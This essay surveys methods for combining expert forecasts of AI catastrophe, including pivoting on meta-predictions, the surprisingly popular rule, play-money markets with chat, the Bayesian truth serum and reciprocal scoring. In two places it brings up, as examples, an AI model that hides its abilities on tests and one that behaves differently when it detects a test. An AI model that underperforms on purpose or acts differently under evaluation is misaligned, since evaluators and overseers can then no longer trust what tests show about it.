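Delphi studies hide participants' names because people may care how changing their minds looks to others. Lukyanov, an economist, has built a mathematical model of a forecaster who wants to be accurate but also fears looking incompetent. After seeing a colleague's forecast, she revises her own less than she should, because a large revision would suggest that her evidence was poor. In the model, an organiser gets better forecasts by disclosing colleagues' forecasts selectively than by disclosing all of them.

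For example, suppose half of all forecasters are competent. If forecasters always see a colleague's forecast, the competent ones have good reason to revise their own 10% of the time and the less competent ones 60% of the time. Someone who revises then has an 86% chance of being less competent, so people will be reluctant to revise. Now suppose the organiser shows a colleague's forecast only when it rests on strong evidence, and that 80% of competent forecasters and 90% of the others should then revise. Because nearly everyone now revises, the chance that someone who does so is less competent drops to 53%, and revising is no longer embarrassing.

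This would reduce neglect as well as improve the average, since the forecaster moves closer to the forecast she should make given her colleague's evidence. But the result comes from a model, and it depends on an organiser who can tell which forecasts are worth showing. In a dispute about AI risk, both sides would want to know who chose the forecasts, because an organiser who thought the danger exaggerated might sincerely judge that the alarming ones rested on weak evidence.

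There is also a strong case for open exchange. People can't use evidence they never see, and the participants in Agranov and colleagues' experiment did better when they saw everyone's evidence as well as their guesses. Withholding a forecast because it seems uninformative could also remove the one fact that makes another forecast informative, as in the example of Alice and Bob's coins.

Anonymity seems a better solution in most cases. It lets everyone see all the forecasts and reasons, but hides who has changed their mind. It works less well in a field where people recognise each other's arguments, and it isn't available to someone like Hubinger, who has already posted a number under his own name. If he lowered it to 2% next year, many people would ask what had been wrong with the first number. Selective disclosure might help people in his position. Publishing revisions routinely might also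 help, because no single revision would stand out.

### Paying for reasons

All these procedures depend on people writing down their reasons, which is more work than typing a number. The malware workshop paid each expert who could accept it a flat $200. The published table includes reasons for 16 of Group A's 17 estimates but only three of Group B's 12. Anyone combining the two groups' views from this table would have plenty of arguments for high estimates and very few for low ones.

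An organiser could pay for the reasons separately, but the effect depends on what is rewarded. The persuasion tournament rewarded participants for persuasive reasons, which encourages people to explain themselves but also rewards clever arguments for false conclusions. If forecasters instead earn money only for beating each other, they have a motive to keep their best evidence secret.

For questions whose answers will become known, the organiser could reward the writer of an explanation according to how much it improves readers' scores. Suppose an explanation moves a reader from 10% to 20% on whether AI will cause a certain kind of accident this year. If the accident happens, the reader's Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.64, and the writer earns 0.17 points. If it doesn't, the reader's score worsens from 0.01 to 0.04, and the writer loses 0.03. When the true chance is 20%, the writer gains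 0.01 points on average. When it is 10%, so that the reader was right to begin with, the writer loses 0.01 on average. The writer therefore earns the most, on average, by moving readers exactly to the true chance.

A payment like this would reward people for making their evidence usable, but it wouldn't reward readers for using it. Readers who are paid for accuracy already have that incentive, and in the experiments with balls higher pay did not close the gap. An organiser also couldn't pay anyone in this way for explaining a forecast of extinction.

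### Why a bet on extinction can't pay the winner

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, £1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 10p and a trader thinks the probability is 20%, she expects to make 10p on each contract she buys. Her purchases push the price up, so her evidence reaches everybody else through the price, even if the traders don't trust or talk to each other.

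We could not infer traders' beliefs from the price of a contract on human extinction, because the buyer would be dead when it paid out. Someone who sells the contract for 10p keeps the 10p in every future in which money is of any use, so even a trader who thinks extinction is 90% likely gains by selling at any price above zero. A Brier score similarly gives everyone a reason to report zero.

Reversing the order of payment gets around this. The doubter pays now, and the worried person pays back more later if humanity survives. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030.

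Such a bet is really a loan, and its terms would reveal little about the borrower's p(doom). Suppose that someone could normally borrow £100 for ten years at 4% a year above inflation, and would repay £148. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that humanity won't survive the ten years, she should be willing to promise up to £150, and if she thinks the chance is 10%, up to £164. The difference amounts to about one percentage point of interest a year, and a lender's doubts about whether she will repay could easily change the rate by more than that.

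Markets can pay out on smaller disasters, such as whether AI will cause a loss of a billion pounds by a certain date. In principle, traders who ignore what others know will also lose money to those who take it into account, because they will tend to buy when the price is too high and sell when it is too low. After enough losses, they may learn or run out of money. But this requires many questions that resolve quickly, and there are few such questions about AI disasters.

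An accurate price wouldn't show that the traders had learned from each other. If half of them trust their own good news too much and the other half trust their own bad news too much, the price may end up about right even though everyone is as stubborn as before. Prices also don't include the traders' reasons, so a researcher who sees a contract trading at 4p can't tell whether the other traders have already allowed for the test result on her desk or have never heard of it.

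## Can questions about other people's answers correct the estimate?

Discussion procedures try to make experts use each other's evidence. An analyst can also accept that experts neglect this evidence, and correct for it when pooling their answers. She asks each expert for an estimate and for a *meta-prediction*, which is a prediction of the other respondents' average estimate. By comparing the meta-predictions with the estimates, she can learn how much of the group's evidence everybody already has.

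### Why an average overcounts what everybody knows

Suppose 100 engineers want to know how often a pump fails to start. All have seen the results of the same 50 trials, in which the pump failed twice, or 4% of the time. Each has also run 50 trials of her own that nobody else has seen. The true failure rate is 20%, so a typical engineer saw ten failures in her own trials.

She has therefore seen 12 failures in 100 trials and estimates 12%, which is also about the average of all the estimates. But if the engineers pooled their trials, they would have about 1,002 failures in 5,050 trials, or 19.8%. The average is too low because every engineer's estimate includes the same 50 trials, which get half the weight even though they are only 1% of the evidence. This is the shared-information problem, and asking another thousand engineers would not reduce it, because their estimates would include the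 shared trials too.

The estimates alone don't reveal the problem, because the average would also be 12% if the engineers had no shared trials and the pump really failed 12% of the time. Meta-predictions distinguish the two cases. The typical engineer thinks the failure rate is 12%, so she expects her colleagues' private trials to show about 12% failures, even though her own showed 20%. She knows they will combine those trials with the shared 4%, so she predicts an average answer of 8%. Without shared trials, she would have predicted 12%.

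### Pivoting

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, turned this idea into a pooling method called pivoting. The analyst moves the average away from the mean meta-prediction:

corrected estimate = mean estimate + k × (mean estimate − mean meta-prediction).

For the engineers, the right value of k is 2, which gives 12% + 2 × 4% = 20%. In general, Rilling (2024) explains in *Neutral Pivoting* that k should be 1/(pw) for a large group, where p is the share of respondents who have private evidence and w is the weight this evidence deserves in their estimates. All the engineers have private evidence, and it deserves half the weight, so p is 1 and w is 0.5.

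An analyst rarely knows p or w. Palley and Soll's cautious version, *minimal pivoting*, sets k to 1, the smallest value the model allows. The corrected estimate is then twice the mean estimate minus the mean meta-prediction, or 2 × 12% − 8% = 16%. Rilling proposes *neutral pivoting*, which sets k to 2. This is the largest k for which the corrected estimate never has a higher expected squared error than the plain average, provided the group is large and reasons as the model assumes.

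Pivoting needs people's independent impressions. The engineers don't have to listen to each other, and the method can fail if they do. If they all met, heard that the average was 12% and adopted it, they would also predict that everyone else would say 12%. The gap between their own estimates and their predictions would disappear, and the analyst couldn't tell that the private trials suggested a higher figure.

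Rilling tested both versions on 12 datasets. The table shows how much each reduced the typical error (the root mean squared error) compared with the plain average.

| Task | Datasets | Minimal pivoting | Neutral pivoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 1 | 5% | 9% |
| Prices of pictured groceries | 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Probability of heads for biased coins | 3 | 8–29% | 8–30% |
| General knowledge | 5 | 4–14% | 8–25% |
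| Winners of basketball games | 2 | 1–2% | 1–3% |

Both versions beat the average in every dataset, which is good evidence that people's meta-predictions contain useful information. The gains were smallest for basketball, the only task that involved predicting future events. This must be partly because luck decides many games, and no pooling method can remove that error. The same would be true of many forecasts about AI.

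The tests also suggest that the right k varies a lot. Looking back at the true answers, Rilling found that the best value was above 2 in nine datasets and above 5 in six. With k at 5, the engineers' mean estimate of 12% and mean meta-prediction of 8% would give 32%. An analyst with those answers could therefore defend 16%, 20% or 32%, depending on k, and has no better basis for choosing k than for choosing the factor for extremising.

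Minimal pivoting may also help less with estimates of AI catastrophe because most of them are near zero. In Palley and Soll's coin experiment, the method helped most with nearly fair coins and less with coins that almost always landed on the same side. People's estimates and meta-predictions both drifted towards 50%, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair.

The formula can give impossible answers. If respondents estimate 3% on average and expect others to say 8%, minimal pivoting gives −2%. Rilling replaced such results with zero, which is acceptable for a trivia question but not for an estimate of extinction risk.

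Rilling also tested a method called the surprising overshoot, which avoids this by always choosing one of the respondents' own estimates. The analyst finds what share of the meta-predictions are higher than the mean estimate. If 10% are, she takes the 90th percentile of the estimates. This method did best in four of the 12 datasets, but it was slightly worse than the plain average in one of the basketball datasets.

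### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Votes can have the same problem as averages. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Most also said, correctly, that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

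Prelec and colleagues' rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. The table applies their simplified model of the two questions to a group of 90 people.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes to expect if the city is the capital | 86 | 60 |
| Yes votes to expect if it isn't | 60 | 15 |
| Average prediction of the yes votes | 73 | 38 |
| Actual yes votes | 60 | 60 |
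| Answer that is more popular than predicted | no | yes |

People in the model know how many yes votes to expect if the city is the capital and how many if it isn't, but they don't know which is true. Their predictions therefore fall between those two numbers. Philadelphia gets 60 yes votes when people predicted 73 on average, so "no" is surprisingly popular even though only 30 people chose it. Columbia also gets 60 yes votes, but people predicted only 38, so "yes" is surprisingly popular.

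Asking people how confident they are would not have distinguished the two questions. On both, the model's yes voters are 67% sure of their answer and its no voters are 83% sure. Any rule that uses only votes and confidence gives the same answer to both, so it will get one of them wrong.

Prelec and colleagues tested their rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the questions where people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

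The improvement might be smaller on ordinary questions, because many of the test questions were likely to mislead a majority. Each question about state capitals named the state's most populous city, and the rule made 48% fewer errors than a majority vote on them. For the general-knowledge test, the researchers chose questions so that the majority in a pilot study had been wrong on about half, yet the rule made only 14% fewer errors. People had mostly predicted a nearly even split, which leaves little room for an answer to be surprisingly popular.

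The art prices are the closest parallel to AI risk. Everybody knows that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so people hesitate to say that a particular one would. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, while a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Prelec and colleagues' rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to put a work above $30,000 from 50% to about 25%. If experts similarly hesitate to predict a catastrophe because they all know that catastrophes are rare, a vote would count that one fact many times.

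But the rule chooses an answer and doesn't give a probability, so it is poorly suited to questions about extinction. Suppose 5% of experts say AI is more likely than not to cause human extinction by 2100, and the experts predicted on average that 3% would say so. The rule would choose "yes" because of a difference of two percentage points. That could make sense only if the experts' combined evidence were enough to answer the question, and nobody has such evidence about 2100. The rule would be more useful for questions about the present, such as whether a particular model behaves differently when it detects a test, because some respondents may know the answer.

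### How many extra questions are enough?

Asking for a single meta-prediction may be enough if any evidence that people share is known to everyone. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, show this for quantities that are the sum of independent pieces of evidence.

For example, three analysts estimate how many thousand more ransomware attacks there will be next year than this year. They all know about a new hacking tool that should add 4. Each also knows one fact that the others don't, and these private facts add 3, subtract 1 and add 2. The analysts therefore estimate 7, 3 and 6, which average 5.3, although their combined evidence supports an estimate of 4 + 3 − 1 + 2 = 8. If the organiser asks the first analyst what the second will say, she answers 4, because she doesn't know the second analyst's private fact. The organiser can then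 subtract 4 from each estimate to find the effect of each private fact, and add these effects to the shared 4 to get 8.

This no longer works if two analysts know some facts that the third doesn't. Frongillo and colleagues prove that one question per expert is still enough, but the questions get harder. The first analyst gives her estimate. The second says how much she expects the truth to exceed the first analyst's answer, and the third says how much she expects it to exceed the sum of the first two answers. Neither sees the earlier answers. In the example they would answer 7, −1 and 2, which add up to 8.

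The third analyst has to predict what the second will predict about the first. The last of nine experts would have to reason about eight unseen answers, most of which are predictions about other answers. Few people are likely to manage this, since most players in the experiment by Eyster and colleagues failed to subtract even one earlier total.

Much simpler questions can also improve the estimate considerably. Frongillo and colleagues' formulas let us compare the error from each kind of question for nine experts, when the organiser can ask as many of each kind as she likes. The error is the share of the variation in the true answer that the best weighted sum of the answers fails to capture in the worst case.

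| What the experts state | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Their own estimates | 64% |
| Also, what they expect each other to estimate | 22% |
| Also, what they expect each other to predict about a third expert | 6% |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary meta-predictions, in which experts predict the answers of named colleagues. With nine experts, this would still require up to 45 answers, one for each expert and one for each pair. If the organiser could ask only three questions in total, the worst-case error would be at least 67%.

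These results assume that the experts reason perfectly and know what evidence each of the others is likely to have seen. They also depend on payments that reward honest answers. The organiser pays each expert according to how well her answer predicts other experts' answers, the true outcome, or both, and the last payment in the chain has to depend on the true outcome. That is impossible for human extinction, so the payments can't guarantee honesty, even if the calculation still works.

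### Asking for the evidence itself

It may be simpler to pay experts to say what they know. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) proposes a way to do this when nobody can check the final answer.

They start with an example in which exchanging probabilities goes badly wrong. Suppose an AI model's test scores have suddenly dropped, and there are three equally likely explanations: the model is hiding its abilities, the test software has a bug, or someone changed the questions. One engineer has ruled out the bug, and another has ruled out a change to the questions. Together, the two engineers could be certain that the model is hiding its abilities, but each puts the probability at 50%, and their colleagues put it at 33%.

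Publishing these answers and repeating the survey might not help. Everyone can see that two engineers have each ruled out something, but not whether they ruled out the same thing. If they assume it was the same thing, they will settle on 50%. If they assume the engineers ruled out different explanations, they will reach 100%. If they think every degree of overlap is equally likely, they will agree on about 69%. The analyst sees only the final number and can't tell which assumption produced it.

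Osipov and Osipov's solution is a prediction market with play money and a public chat. Everyone starts with the same amount and trades contracts on the hypothesis. At the end, a random draw decides whether the contracts pay, with a probability equal to the final price. If the final price is 70 points, a contract has a 70% chance of paying 100 points. The organiser then gives out real rewards in proportion to how much play money each person has.

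The engineer who has ruled out the bug can buy contracts at 33 points and post her evidence in the chat. If it convinces the others, the price rises to 50 and she makes a profit. Her colleague can then buy at 50, post his own evidence, and profit as the price rises to 100. Both have a reason to publish what they know, so other people don't have to infer it from the price.

This would also avoid the problem with bets on extinction, since the draw happens while everyone is alive. But traders profit from moving the final price, whether or not they move it towards the truth. An engineer who posts a false but convincing test result earns as much as one who posts a real one. The scheme therefore relies on other participants to check the evidence, which they often can't do with unpublished results from an AI laboratory. A laboratory might also forbid its staff from posting such results.

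Osipov and Osipov cite a study that gives some support for letting people share evidence directly in a chat. Participants used a market to work out the order in which three genes activate each other. When they kept their information private and could learn from others only through prices, the market failed to combine the information in half of the cases. When all the information was public, the final price matched the correct probability every time. However, the study didn't test whether people would volunteer their evidence when a random draw determines the payout.

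### Rewards when nobody will learn the answer

The *Bayesian truth serum* is a scoring method that Prelec devised for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The organiser rewards accurate predictions, and also rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The reward for an answer is

ln(actual share of respondents who gave it / predicted share).

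Suppose laboratory employees say whether they put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. They typically predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% actually say yes. A "yes" scores ln(30/20) = 0.41, and a "no" scores ln(70/80) = −0.13.

Respondents have a reason to be honest because their own opinions are evidence of what other people think. A worried employee will tend to think that worry is more common than her less worried colleagues realise. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than respondents predict on average, and an employee who isn't worried expects the same of "no". Osipov and Osipov mention that the method could be used to estimate the probability that humanity survives past 2100.

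The method doesn't directly reward people for agreeing with the majority. If everyone correctly predicts that 95% will say no, saying no earns nothing. But people may still conform if they expect others to be dishonest. An employee who thinks her worried colleagues will hide their fears may expect "yes" to be rarer than predicted, and so answer "no" herself. The method also rewards people for reporting their beliefs honestly even if those beliefs all rest on the same mistaken argument.

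*Reciprocal scoring* relies more heavily on agreement. The 2022 persuasion tournament used it for forecasts about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and the most accurate of these predictions earned the highest scores. The method assumes that the best way to predict the answers of careful, well-informed forecasters is to work out the right answer oneself.

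But someone who knows the other forecasters can predict their answers without thinking about AI. A participant who believes the risk is 20%, and knows that superforecasters usually say less than 1%, should predict less than 1% for them. She can still report her own 20% honestly, because the organisers score only her prediction of the others' answers. Conformity becomes a danger if an analyst later treats high scores as a sign of good judgement and gives the high scorers' estimates more weight.

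In the tournament, such weights would have lowered the estimates of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among both experts and superforecasters, people with better reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. The fifth of AI experts with the best scores gave a median probability of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, about a third of the median for all AI experts.

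This could mean that better forecasters see less danger. The institute reports some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions. But the same pattern could arise if people assume that others think as they do. Suppose the group's median is 1%, and everyone predicts a median halfway between 1% and their own estimate. Someone whose own estimate is 1% will predict the median correctly. Someone whose estimate is 21% will predict 11% and score worse, even if they are right about AI.

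The superforecasters' results also suggest caution. They had better reciprocal scores than the experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their advantage may come more from familiarity with each other than from insight.

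### Would experts' meta-predictions be good enough?

Researchers appear to have tried only one of these methods, reciprocal scoring, on estimates of AI catastrophe. The tests of pivoting and the surprisingly popular rule used questions with known answers, and the proposals for additional queries and a market with a chat are mostly theoretical.

Pivoting would be the easiest to apply, because it needs only one more question in an ordinary survey. Its accuracy would depend on how well people understand their peers. In the pump example, the engineers know their colleagues have each run 50 private trials. If they wrongly thought each colleague had run only ten, they would predict an average answer of about 5.3% instead of 8%. Neutral pivoting would then give 25%, well above the true 20%. This mistake is realistic, since people in several experiments underestimated their peers' accuracy.

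The opposite mistake would hide the shared-information problem. An engineer might assume that her colleagues have seen the same results and predict that they will all say 12%. If everyone did this, the analyst would find no gap to correct. AI researchers who mostly talk to people with similar views could easily make this mistake.

If enough respondents overestimated their peers' answers, as the most worried participants in the tournament did, pivoting would move the estimate in the wrong direction. With a mean estimate of 12% and a mean meta-prediction of 18%, minimal pivoting gives 6% and neutral pivoting gives zero. The correction would then result from people's ignorance of each other's views rather than from the evidence.

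Respondents could avoid this error by looking up an earlier survey, but that would introduce a different error. If they have all read that AI researchers gave a mean of 18% last time, many will predict that the mean will be 18% again. If the new mean is 20%, minimal pivoting would adjust it to 22%. But the gap between 20% and 18% would mostly show how much opinion had changed since the earlier survey, rather than how much private evidence the respondents had.

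Pivoting also assumes that people start from a common prior and disagree only because they have seen different evidence. If sceptics and worried experts have different priors, a gap between their estimates and meta-predictions could come from those priors. Moving the average further would then make the pooled estimate more extreme without making it more accurate.

Researchers could test how serious these problems are on questions about AI that will soon have answers. A panel such as LEAP could ask its members for an estimate and a meta-prediction on each question before they see anyone else's views. Once the answers are known, it could compare the accuracy of pivoting with that of the plain average. It could also check which members had predicted their peers well. If pivoting improved forecasts of AI progress, researchers would have a reason to try it on estimates of catastrophic risk, though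 estimates close to zero would remain the hardest case.
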